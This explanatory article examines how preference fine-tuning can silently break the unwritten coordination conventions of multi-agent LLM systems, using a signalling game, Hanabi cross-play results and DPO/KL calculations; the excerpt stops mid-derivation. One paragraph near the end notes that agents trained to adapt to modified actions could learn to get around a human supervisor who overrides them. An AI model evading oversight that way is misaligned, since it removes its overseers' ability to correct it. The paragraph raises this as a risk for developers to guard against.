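# How preference fine-tuning can break the coordination conventions of multi-agent systems

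## Conventions, trained agents and preference fine-tuning

A multi-agent system is a group of programs that divide a task and pass work to one another. Many of these programs now run on large language models. The agents coordinate partly through their code or instructions and partly through unwritten conventions, such as taking a certain signal to mean a certain thing or having one agent always go first. Developers keep retraining the models, often by preference fine-tuning, which is further training on judgements of which outputs are better. If this training makes one agent depart from a convention that its partners still follow, the agents may no longer work well together, even though each works well alone.

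In a two-player game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, tries to guess which. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without penalty. She can also remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, which takes 5 off the pair's reward, or end the game for a joint reward of 1. A right guess earns the pair 10, a wrong one loses them 10, and Bob can decline to guess for 0.5. If two copies of one language model play, and both treat "light on" as cat, they score 10 every round. The developer then retrains the copy that plays Bob to suit a new preference about good answers, and as a side effect it comes to treat "light on" as a warning, and a warning as meaning dog. Bob now guesses dog when Alice turns the light on for a cat, and cat when she leaves it off for a dog, so the pair loses 10 every round. Two retrained copies, both using the new code, would still score 10.

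The retraining in this story is invented, but the game and the clash are real. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) paired different language models in the game and found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat. In one recorded episode, its partner, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, took "on" to mean dog. According to Gemini's written reasoning, there was "no inherent reason" to prefer either code, though it then settled on one. GPT-5.2's reasoning described the opposite code as the natural one. Nobody had retrained either model for the experiment, so the episode shows the harm a mismatch does but not whether fine-tuning would produce one.

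### What makes a pattern a convention

The standard account of conventions comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), and *Convention for One* (2026) describes it as still arguably the received view. Lewis starts from coordination problems, in which people do well by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people, A and B, who want to dine together and do not care where. In each cell of the payoff table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

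| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Lewis defines a convention as a regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring situation that meets five conditions: (1) everyone follows it; (2) everyone expects the others to follow it; (3) members have roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions; (4) given that nearly everyone follows it, each member wants any remaining person to follow it too; and (5) there is an alternative regularity, incompatible with the first, that members would want everyone to follow if nearly everyone were following it instead. These conditions must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on.

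The fourth condition is stronger than a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by deviating alone, because each party must also want the *others* not to deviate. The fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary. Both conditions hold for two players who share a code in the lamp game, since "on means cat" and "on means dog" each earn 10 points as long as both players use the same one. Removing the wall earns 5 points with any partner who can see, whatever that partner believes about lamps. The convention earns 5 points more, but only if the other player follows it too.

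Philosophers have criticised nearly every clause of Lewis's definition, and several reject its requirement of common knowledge. Tyler Burge, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, imagined an isolated people who believe for religious reasons that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional, because a language can be arbitrary without its speakers believing that it is. This view suits trained agents well. GPT-5.2's reasoning about the "natural" meaning of the lamp resembles the belief of Burge's isolated people, and we can see that the lamp has two workable codes without settling what a language model knows about its partner's knowledge. For programs, it is safer to keep Lewis's structure, drop most of the psychology, and define a convention as a shared pattern of behaviour that each agent follows because the others do,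 and that could have been different. Coordination is tacit when agents rely on a convention without written rules and without having discussed how to coordinate.

Conventions don't always require everyone to do the same thing. *Convention for One* sets out three basic forms: matching, as with the restaurants; complementary action, as when one dancer steps forward and the other back; and signalling, as with the lamp. A pair of coding agents could easily have all three, such as a shared way of naming files, a settled arrangement in which one edits and the other tests, and a phrase that means "finished, your turn".

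A written protocol can serve the same purpose, and its failures tend to be easier to notice. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), which studies the overhead of coordination in teams of language models, gives examples of such protocols in system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Under one rule, an agent must combine both partners' information in an explicit block before it proposes a final answer, and its partner must reject any proposal that lacks the block. When software checks the protocol, a breach stops the program. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a developer whose sub-agent produced an array where the interface it was calling required a string. Compatibility faults of this sort made up 1.4% of the issues in the paper's catalogue, but the catalogue includes only problems that somebody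 noticed and reported. It can miss failures like Bob misreading the lamp, which produces no error because "dog" is a valid guess.

Social norms differ in another way. In the chapter *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri ties them to situations of mixed motives, where following the rule may mean giving something up. People comply on condition that they expect others to comply and believe that others think they *ought* to, sometimes under threat of punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) also describes an account on which accountability, the standing to praise and blame one another, distinguishes norms from other practices. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms because people resent those who break them, but Margaret Gilbert replied that this tendency is not enough, because an "ought" is part of the very idea of convention.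 For software, the narrower notion of convention, without the "ought", is the useful one. Nobody gossips about Bob's misreading or reproaches him for it, so unless somebody builds in a penalty or a correction, nothing makes the retrained agent return to the convention.

Cooperation in a social dilemma differs from following a convention because each player has a motive not to cooperate. In Bicchieri's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does. But nobody gains from a misread lamp, and training an agent to be more generous would not fix the misreading, because even a perfectly benevolent Bob would still guess dog. Experiments on social dilemmas are therefore at best indirect evidence about conventions.

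### In the weights or in the memory

A language model can hold its side of a convention in its weights, the numbers that training sets, or in memory, meaning text about past interactions that the system puts into the model's prompt. Gemini's use of "on" for cat is in its weights, since it appears in a fresh game with no past rounds. Strictly, two copies that agree only because they are copies share a habit, which becomes a convention in the full sense once training or use has made each copy's behaviour depend on the other's. When the convention is in memory, the model adapts to the text in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. This is called in-context learning.

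Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied conventions of the second kind with a naming game, in which agents meet in random pairs and score by producing the same name. Each agent's prompt listed its last five encounters, and groups of 24 agents that began with empty memories came to agree on a single name. In a two-name version, an agent that had matched its first partner repeated the name 99.4% of the time, and one that had failed to match switched 97.3% of the time. The agreed name is stored only in the prompt, so erasing the five entries would remove it, but the agents' disposition to choose names based on those entries, roughly by keeping what worked and changing what failed, is in the weights.

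Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can directly overwrite a convention stored in them. It can affect a convention held in memory only by changing how the model uses the stored history, because it cannot edit the history itself.

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, provide direct evidence that preference fine-tuning can teach models to form conventions. People who talk repeatedly about the same object shorten their description of it and keep using the short form, but the models they tested did not. The researchers built about 21,000 pairs of utterances from television scripts. For an object already mentioned, the preferred utterance used the short form and the rejected one repeated the long form. For a first mention, the preference was reversed. After brief supervised training and then optimisation on these pairs,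 the models shortened their messages by up to 26% over a game of repeated descriptions, and the listener, a GPT-4o-mini model that had not been retrained, picked out the right object with increasing accuracy. Preference fine-tuning of one partner therefore improved coordination with an unchanged partner, though only because the training pairs were designed to teach this behaviour. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, produced a similar ability using simulated games between models, and found that they had to train for both success and brevity.

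Training can also change how models use history in ways that reduce cooperation. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at successive stages of training, across seven model families. In six two-choice games, showing the models more past rounds lowered average cooperation at every checkpoint after supervised or preference- and reward-based training. At each of these two stages, the drop was steeper than in the original pretrained model in six of the seven families. The games were social dilemmas, so the result does not show a broken convention, but it does show that models can respond differently to the same record of past play after an update.

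A single agent can run into the same difficulty with itself. *Convention for One* describes a woman who takes a pill at night and tips over the bottle so that she will know in the morning that she has taken it. The example counters the philosopher Andrei Marmor, who had argued that there could be no conventions for one because nobody is ignorant of their own past conduct. Forgetful people can be ignorant of it, and so can a language model that leaves notes in a file for its next session. If the developer installs a new checkpoint between sessions, a different model reads the notes and may not interpret them as the old one intended.

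### From comparisons to an updated model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three kinds of training that follow a model's initial training on text. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples to teach the model to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves it on tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference fine-tuning is most useful where no such check exists, and Lambert characterises it as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. It trains the model on judgments that one whole response is better than another.

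*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, describes the classic recipe for preference fine-tuning. A team of 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on them with supervised learning. Contractors then ranked several outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

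The Bradley–Terry model is a common way to turn comparisons into scores. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, it assumes that a judge prefers $y_1$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only differences in reward matter, so two answers with equal rewards are each preferred half the time. Training the reward model means choosing $r$ to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

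Left to chase this reward freely, the language model would drift into strange outputs that the reward model happens to overrate. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) therefore added a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and the penalty became standard. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big),$$

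where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, normally the supervised version that it started from. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, here the new model's outputs from the old model's. A large $\beta$ keeps the new model close to the old one, and a small $\beta$ lets the reward dominate. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the outputs it learned from, and without a restraint the language model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

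The same paper introduced a shortcut, DPO, which dispenses with the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which each output's old probability is multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned this around and wrote the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities. Training then comes down to minimising a single loss over pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

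$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each step of direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the strongest effect on pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes DPO as a standard alternative for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

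Neither formula includes a partner, only a prompt, an answer and a verdict on the answer. In the usual data, the prompt comes from one user and the answer from one assistant. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025) objects on formal grounds that a model trained by DPO is optimal only if its actions take effect as it issued them, whereas partners in a group reinterpret them. In the paper's example, an assistant suggests turning over an odd-numbered card in a logic puzzle, and the group turns over the right cards plus an even-numbered one that it should have left alone. The omission lies more in the data than in the mathematics. Ordinary preference data doesn't measure how an answer affects a partner, but other training data could. Nath and colleagues built their own training pairs by scoring each intervention on how far it advanced the group's task, and a developer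 could score answers by whether a particular partner understood them.

### Self-play and cross-play

Researchers who train game-playing agents have long had a pair of measurements that separates skill from compatibility. A self-play score is the joint performance of an agent with a copy of itself, or with the partner it trained with. A cross-play score is the joint performance of agents that trained separately. If they are also meeting for the first time, with no chance to agree or adapt beforehand, the task is zero-shot coordination, and they may have to fall back on focal points, options that stand out to everyone. Because an agent may behave differently in each role, Hayler and colleagues average over both assignments:

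$$J(i,j)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi_i^1,\pi_j^2)+J(\pi_j^1,\pi_i^2)\big].$$

Here $\pi_i^1$ is agent $i$ in the first role, and the $J$ on the right is the joint score of a given pairing. The same formula also applies to one model before and after an update, although the two checkpoints share most of their training, unlike Gemini and GPT.

In the lamp game, the old checkpoint scores 10 in self-play. If retraining reverses the code in both roles, the new checkpoint also scores 10 in self-play, but cross-play between old and new scores −10. If retraining reverses only how the model guesses, an old Alice with a new Bob scores −10 and a new Alice with an old Bob scores 10, so the cross-play average is 0. The new checkpoint also misreads its own signals, so its self-play score drops to −10. A developer who tests the new model only against copies of itself would therefore catch the second change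 but miss the first.

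## Why a change of preferences might break a convention

The argument that preference fine-tuning can break a convention has four premises:

1. The agents' joint success depends on an arbitrary shared pattern of behaviour.
2. Fine-tuning changes an agent's behaviour at the points where the agents use that pattern.
3. The agent's partners do not adapt before the mismatch does harm.
4. The tests that developers usually run do not show the problem.

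If premises 1 to 3 hold, the agents stop working well together. Premise 4 matters because developers can fix failures they catch before release. Most experiments bear on only one premise. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can often coordinate without communicating, by settling on options that stand out. In both the lamp game and more complex games, Hayler and colleagues traced most failures between their agents to mismatched assumptions about shared conventions. Both results support premise 1 but leave premise 2 open, because neither comes from retraining a model.

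### Why an agent might keep the convention anyway

The most serious objection is to premise 2. An agent that gains from coordinating has a reason to follow the convention even after its preferences change. A driver who comes to prefer the left side of the road will still keep right in France.

Suppose that two agents each earn 1 if they choose the same option and nothing otherwise. An update then gives one of them a bonus $b$ for choosing option B, whatever its partner does. If a share $q$ of its partners plays A, choosing A earns $q$ on average and choosing B earns $1-q+b$. A is therefore the better choice as long as

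$$q>\frac{1+b}{2}.$$

When 95% of partners play A, the convention survives any bonus below 0.9, which is almost the whole value of coordinating. It can even survive when every agent gets the bonus. If all the others play A, an agent that switches alone gives up 1 to gain $b$, although everyone would earn $1+b$ if they all switched together. When only 60% of partners play A, a bonus above 0.2 is enough to break the convention.

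Simulated learners have also kept to conventions that they did not prefer. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, put 24 agents in a grid world with 685 berry plants. In most runs, an agent earned a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Agents could also replant unripe berries in a different colour. Berries ripened faster when more plants shared their colour, so all the agents ate best when the whole field was one colour, but they had different favourite colours. Each agent's own neural network learned by trial and error from that agent's experience alone.

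When the field started all yellow and four equal groups had different favourites, the agents learned to leave the field as it was and ate as much as the game allowed. Even when all 24 agents preferred red, they did not turn a yellow field red. Agents also learned to support new conventions against their own tastes. In longer runs, the field began with an even mix of five colours, and the groups had 11, 5, 4 and 4 members. Each group first planted its own colour, but the blue group and later the yellow group switched to planting red, the favourite of the group of 11.

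Very strong tastes could still change the outcome. A group of 8 could pull the field towards its colour against a group of 16 with a mild preference, once the smaller group's preference was intense enough. Köster and colleagues also proved a condition that resembles the bonus threshold. Let $F(x)$ be the ripening rate of a colour that covers a share $x$ of the field, and let $m$ be the largest share that one agent can convert by itself. If an agent values its favourite berry $t$ times as much as the dominant one, a one-colour field is a Nash equilibrium as long as

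$$t<\frac{F(1)-F(1-m)}{F(m)}.$$

The numerator is the ripening that the agent loses on the dominant colour, and the denominator is the ripening it gains on its own colour. When $m$ is small, the agent's preference has to be very strong before replanting is worthwhile.

The berry game does not test fine-tuning. No agent's tastes changed partway through a run, and the game mixes coordination with a temptation to let others do the planting. More importantly, every agent kept learning alongside the others, so breaking a convention lowered its own reward. The agents were also slow to change conventions. In one version, the researchers drew the 24 players for each episode at random from 12 networks, so the most common taste varied between episodes. The agents did not learn to match the colour to each new mix, though they could have earned more by doing so. Learners like these might keep a good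 convention for a long time, but might also keep an old one long after a partner has changed.

The objection can also apply to premise 3, since partners might adapt to the updated agent. Language models can do this within a series of interactions, but not reliably. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), pairs of models repeatedly played a game in which both players want to match but each prefers a different option. Without communication, pairs of GPT-4o agents went from almost never matching to matching moderately often. When they could exchange messages, they improved only slightly and did worse overall.

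Adapting is harder when an agent does not know that its partners have changed. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), agents made guesses and received feedback on the group's result, but could not see one another's guesses. Some agents running on the Qwen3 model did not realise that the others had changed their guesses, so they took the changing feedback for a contradiction. The paper calls the result "paralysis under coordination ambiguity". The partner of a newly updated agent may be in a similar position, seeing worse results without being told of the update. Willingness to switch is not enough either, because if an old agent and an updated one both change their choice after a mismatch, they swap options and still do not match.

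### What the fine-tuning objective leaves out

The agents in the berry game had a reason to follow the convention because their rewards depended on what the others did. The usual reward in preference fine-tuning does not depend on what an agent's partners do, so an agent can stop following a convention without receiving less reward.

In an invented example, two coding agents share a folder. One lists the bugs it finds in a file, and the other looks for that file and fixes the bugs. Nobody has told them what to call the file. Each independently picks "bugs.txt" 90% of the time and "issues.txt" the other 10%, so they pick the same name with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. When they pick different names, the fixing agent finds no list, assumes there are no bugs, and stops without an error.

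The developer now fine-tunes one agent on comparisons between single answers, and the judges find "issues.txt" slightly clearer. The learned reward for B is 0.3 higher than for A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.3 means that judges prefer B in only 57% of comparisons. At the exact optimum of KL-regularised training, each option's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$. With $\beta=0.1$, the default setting that Rafailov and colleagues used, the odds of A against B become

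$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(B)}=\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times e^{-0.3/0.1}\approx 0.45.$$

The updated agent therefore picks A about 31% of the time, down from 90%. It matches a partner that has not been updated 35% of the time and a copy of itself 57% of the time.

Rafailov and colleagues derive this optimum by rewriting the training objective as a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the model and the distribution given by the formula. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when the model matches that distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the result as tilting the old model towards responses with high reward. In the example, a slight preference among judges tilts the model enough to reverse its usual choice.

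The KL penalty does not prevent this. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers usually apply the reward at the end of an answer and spread the penalty over its tokens, the pieces of text that the model produces one at a time. The penalty on each token is $\beta$ times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one. If one token decides between the two names, B's penalty is $0.1\times\ln(0.69/0.1)\approx0.19$, which leaves about 0.11 of its 0.3 advantage. A has become less likely, so its penalty is negative and adds about 0.11 to its reward. Both names now have the same reward after the penalty, so training no longer pushes the model toward either one.

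The KL divergence at the deciding token is about 1 nat. If the rest of a 500-token message does not change, the average is only 0.002 nats per token, and the model would appear almost unchanged to a developer who monitors that average.

The outcome depends heavily on the size of the reward gap and on $\beta$, as the table shows for an old agent that picks A 90% of the time.

| $\beta$ | Reward gap for B | Judges preferring B | New agent picks A | Match rate, old with old | Match rate, old with new | Match rate, new with new |
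|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 57% | 83% | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 57% | 31% | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 62% | 6% | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.89 |

Rafailov and colleagues used the gentler setting of 0.5 for summarisation, and the convention mostly survives at that setting. In the bottom row, the new agent coordinates better with its own copies than the old agents did with each other, but its match rate with an old partner has collapsed. A self-play test would therefore show an improvement. Tests of single answers would not reveal the problem either. Even in the middle row, the same judges would prefer the new agent's file name to the old agent's about 54% of the time, with ties for identical names split evenly, so the developer would see a modest gain in quality. These match rates apply to single pairs, and the average for a larger group also depends on how many of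 its members have the update.

Some developers leave the penalty out. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several studies in which reinforcement learning on language models worked better with $\beta=0$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective then makes no reference to the old model. Even a slightly higher reward for B would make always picking B optimal, and an agent that did so would match an old partner only 10% of the time.

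The same formula also shows when a convention is safe. If the old agent picked A 99% of the time instead of 90%, the middle row's settings would lower this only to 83%. If the judges were indifferent between the names, the odds of A against B would not change. If the reward also included 1 for matching an old partner, the average reward would be 0.9 for A and $0.1+0.3=0.4$ for B, and the same training would raise the agent's use of A from 90% to 99.9%. So the objection about bonuses is right for agents whose rewards include coordination.

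Real training only approximates the optimum, and developers may stop it early. The judges may also never have compared file names, and then any shift would have to carry over from what the model learned on other prompts. The calculation shows that a weak preference can break a convention, but only experiments can determine how often this happens.

### Four routes to a broken convention

Fine-tuning could break a convention by changing an agent's goals, its default choice between equally good options, the form of its signals, or its reading of other agents' signals.

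A change of goals gives the agent a reason to want a different outcome. Suppose a developer fine-tunes an agent to be more cautious, and it now prefers that others make the first edit to a shared document. If its partners have always waited for it to begin, everyone now waits. The bonus calculation fits this case well. An agent that understood how much the delay hurt the team might go back to editing first, unless its new preference was very strong.

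Defaults can change even when the agent has no preference between the outcomes. When two names or meeting points are equally good, a small influence can break the tie. Hayler and colleagues found that their language-model agents had a strong bias towards conventions based on the meanings of words, mainly through alphabetical order. When Köster and colleagues made one colour brighter than the rest in the berry game, four equally large groups converged on it. Retraining might change which option is salient to a model.

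Reinforcement learning may also narrow a model's choices. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training to maximise average reward tends to concentrate a model on a few of many comparably good outcomes, because of the objective itself rather than a lack of exploration. The KL penalty only counteracts this pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* likewise finds that, with a weak penalty and equal rewards, the distribution that training aims for tends to be concentrated. This narrowing can help or harm coordination. If the agent in the file example came to pick A every time, its match rate with an old partner would rise from 0.82 to 0.9, but if it came to pick B every time, the rate would fall to 0.1. Judges who look at single answers would have no reason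 to prefer one result to the other.

An agent can also keep its goals and its choices but express them differently. For example, it might have ended its part of a job with "DONE" before fine-tuning, and afterwards ask whether any changes are needed, because judges prefer the friendlier ending. Judges who think of the reader as a person would be right to prefer it, but a partner agent that waits for "DONE" before starting work may take the question to mean that the job is unfinished and keep waiting. Preference fine-tuning largely changes style, so signals like this seem especially likely to be changed.

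Finally, the updated agent may misread signals that its partners still send in the old way, as Bob did in the invented retraining of the lamp game. A partner's message is part of the prompt, so training that changes how a model responds to some prompts can also change how it interprets its partners. For example, a model might learn from conversations with users that "OK" means "carry on". If its partner uses "OK" to mean "I'll take it from here", both will do the same work. This problem would not show up in a test where the updated agent only sends messages.

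### When partners reinterpret an agent's actions

Signals are vulnerable because their effect depends on how the receiver interprets them. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) provides a general way to describe this dependence. Reinforcement learning normally assumes a Markov decision process, in which an agent observes a state and chooses an action, which the environment then carries out. The paper adds a function $P_A$ that gives the probability that each action takes place, given the state and the agent's policy. This function could represent a human who overrides a robot's choices or a damaged motor that fails to carry them out.

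Nath and colleagues apply this model to collaboration by letting a partner do the modifying:

$$P_A(a\mid s,\pi^I)=\sum_{a'}\pi^I(a'\mid s)\,\pi^C(a\mid s,a').$$

Here $\pi^I(a'\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent chooses action $a'$ in state $s$, and $\pi^C(a\mid s,a')$ is the probability that the collaborator turns $a'$ into $a$. In the lamp game, we can treat the guess Alice wants from Bob as her action. If Bob starts reading the lamp the opposite way, he turns every intended "cat" into "dog".

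This lets them turn their objection to DPO into a theorem that preference optimisation produces an agent that is optimal only when nobody modifies its actions. They first show that the trained policy gives each action a probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)$, where $Q$ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation. This equation defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of the best continuation. They then use a result from Langlois and Everitt that the equation does not contain $P_A$, so its solution is the same however others modify the agent's actions. With such a policy, Alice would keep using the old code and lose 10 points a round, whereas a policy that took Bob's reversal into account would reverse the code too and earn 10.

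Nath and colleagues state the theorem for a broad family of preference-optimisation methods, but their proof covers only DPO and a close relative, identity preference optimisation (IPO). A policy that has lost its guarantee of being optimal may still do well, and it takes experiments, such as the group tasks that Nath and colleagues ran, to find out how much the loss matters in practice. If the developer trained both the old agent and the new one with these methods, the theorem applies equally to both, so it does not prove that an update makes coordination worse. It supports the weaker claim that nothing in the objective keeps an agent's signals in line with how its partner reads them. The old agent's signals may have suited its partner by luck or through shared training, and an update can undo that. Scoring messages by whether a partner understood them would help, but the benefit may disappear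 when the partner is updated.

Some learning methods do take modifications into account. Langlois and Everitt prove that a method which directly maximises the total reward collected, as evolution strategies do, remains optimal when others modify the agent's actions. An agent trained this way could learn that Bob has reversed the code and adjust to him. But it could also learn to get around a human supervisor who keeps overriding it, so they regard an agent that ignores modifications as safer in some settings. A developer who trains agents to adapt to how others respond would have to make sure that they do not also learn to evade oversight.

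## How well separately trained agents coordinate

The first premise is that agents succeed together partly because they share arbitrary patterns. Researchers test this by comparing agents' self-play scores with their cross-play scores. These experiments use separate training runs or different language models, not one model before and after preference fine-tuning, but they show how much a team can lose when a shared pattern is missing, whatever the cause.

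### Private meanings in Hanabi

Much of this work uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a benchmark for AI. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see every hand but their own. The team builds five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5, and each card in a stack earns a point, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a teammate a hint. To give a hint, the player names one colour or one rank and points out every card of that kind in the teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, which the team can regain by discarding cards or completing stacks. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card out of order, and under the published rules it scores 0 if it loses all three.

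Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to reveal both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards it needs to play. Good players therefore infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. If a teammate points out a single red card early in the game, it is probably a red 1 that is ready to play, since there would be little reason to mention it otherwise. In a more advanced move, the "finesse", one player gives a hint that would lead a teammate to play a card too early. The player whose turn comes in between sees the mistake coming, concludes that they must hold the missing card, and plays it unseen, so the teammate can then play the hinted card safely.

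People can work out what a hint means by asking why a teammate would give it. Agents that learn through self-play can use any hint for any instruction, without a reason, as long as the partner learns to respond to it. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so a code that gives each of the five colours a different meaning has 120 equally good versions. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that hinted one particular colour to have its partner discard the partner's first card. A separately trained agent took the same hint to mean that it should play its second card.

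### What the 2020 scores measure

Bard and colleagues found in 2019 that learned Hanabi policies were reasonable in self-play but "extremely brittle" with unfamiliar teammates. Hu and colleagues later measured this drop in performance. They trained 12 agents with a leading method of the time, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), using four network designs and three random seeds for each. A seed fixes the random numbers that a training run uses, including the network's starting weights. They trained another 12 agents the same way but with the extra task of predicting whether each card was playable, discardable or unknown. They also downloaded a published self-play agent for a separate test with human players and reported its scores.

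| Agents | How the partners differ in cross-play | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | Seed, and usually network design | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with the prediction task | Seed, and usually network design | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Published self-play agent | Seed only | 23.99 | 20.99 |

The fall from 24 points to 2.5 does not isolate the effect of changing the seed, because 54 of the 66 possible pairs among 12 agents combine two different network designs. The only figure for seeds alone is the published agent's loss of 3 points, which probably understates the usual loss because Hu and colleagues chose this agent for its cross-play score. They also don't say whether this agent had trained with the prediction task. In the 12-agent groups, that task cut the loss from about 21 points to about 6, apparently by encouraging agents to act on facts about the cards. All three self-play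 scores in the table are within 0.12 points of each other, so they are almost no help in identifying which agents can work with partners they didn't train with.

Hu and colleagues then had 20 members of a board-game club play with the published agent. These pairs averaged 9.15 points, even though teams kept their points when they ran out of lives, which happened in 85% of games. The players were not experts, which accounts for some of the drop, but an agent trained by other-play, a method that discourages arbitrary conventions, averaged 15.75 with the same people. The published agent's policy never changed, yet it scored about 24 with its training partner, 21 with agents from other seeds, and 9 with humans.

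### The same game described in words

Agents trained by self-play do not always develop private codes. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called R3D2 entirely through self-play. In two-player games, R3D2 agents trained from different seeds scored on par with R3D2 agents paired with copies of themselves, which they describe as a first for Hanabi agents trained by self-play.

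They changed how the agent perceives the game. Earlier agents received the state of play as a long string of bits and chose from a fixed, numbered list of actions. R3D2 reads a short text that lists the tokens, the stacks, the visible hands and the hints so far. Its actions are also phrases, such as "reveal blue 2", which tells player 2 about their blue cards. A small language model turns the situation $s$ and each possible action $a$ into lists of numbers, and the network combines the two to estimate the action's value. In the simplest version of this design, on which R3D2 builds, the value is

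$$Q(s,a)=f(s)^{\top}g(a),$$

where $f$ encodes the situation and $g$ encodes the action.

Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that text handles the colour symmetry implicitly, because two situations that differ only in colour have nearly the same description. A network that represents "reveal blue" and "reveal red" similarly may also be less likely to learn unrelated meanings for them. An agent that read the same descriptions but still chose from a fixed list of actions did better in cross-play than the older type, but worse than R3D2.

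The comparison used three seeds, and cross-play scores fell below self-play scores in games with more players. The seeds also shared a network design and started from the same pretrained language model, which may have steered them towards similar conventions. Even so, the result shows that self-play alone is not enough to cause the mismatch seen in the 2020 scores. Whether an agent learns an arbitrary code depends on both how it trains and what it can perceive. Hayler and colleagues report that the best current methods for zero-shot coordination in Hanabi score above 24 points, so the early losses were not inherent in the game.

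### Language models and the lamp

Language models might be expected to coordinate well with unfamiliar partners because they receive every task in words. Hayler and colleagues tested this in nine small games, including the lamp game with Alice and Bob, which they call Cat & Dog. The models had no training on the games. Their prompts gave the rules and the aim, which was to score well with independently developed partners.

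In Cat & Dog, a signal earns the pair 10 if Bob reads it correctly and loses 10 if he does not, while removing the wall earns a safe 5. If $p$ is the probability that Bob uses the same code as Alice and acts on it, the lamp earns on average

$$10p-10(1-p)=20p-10.$$

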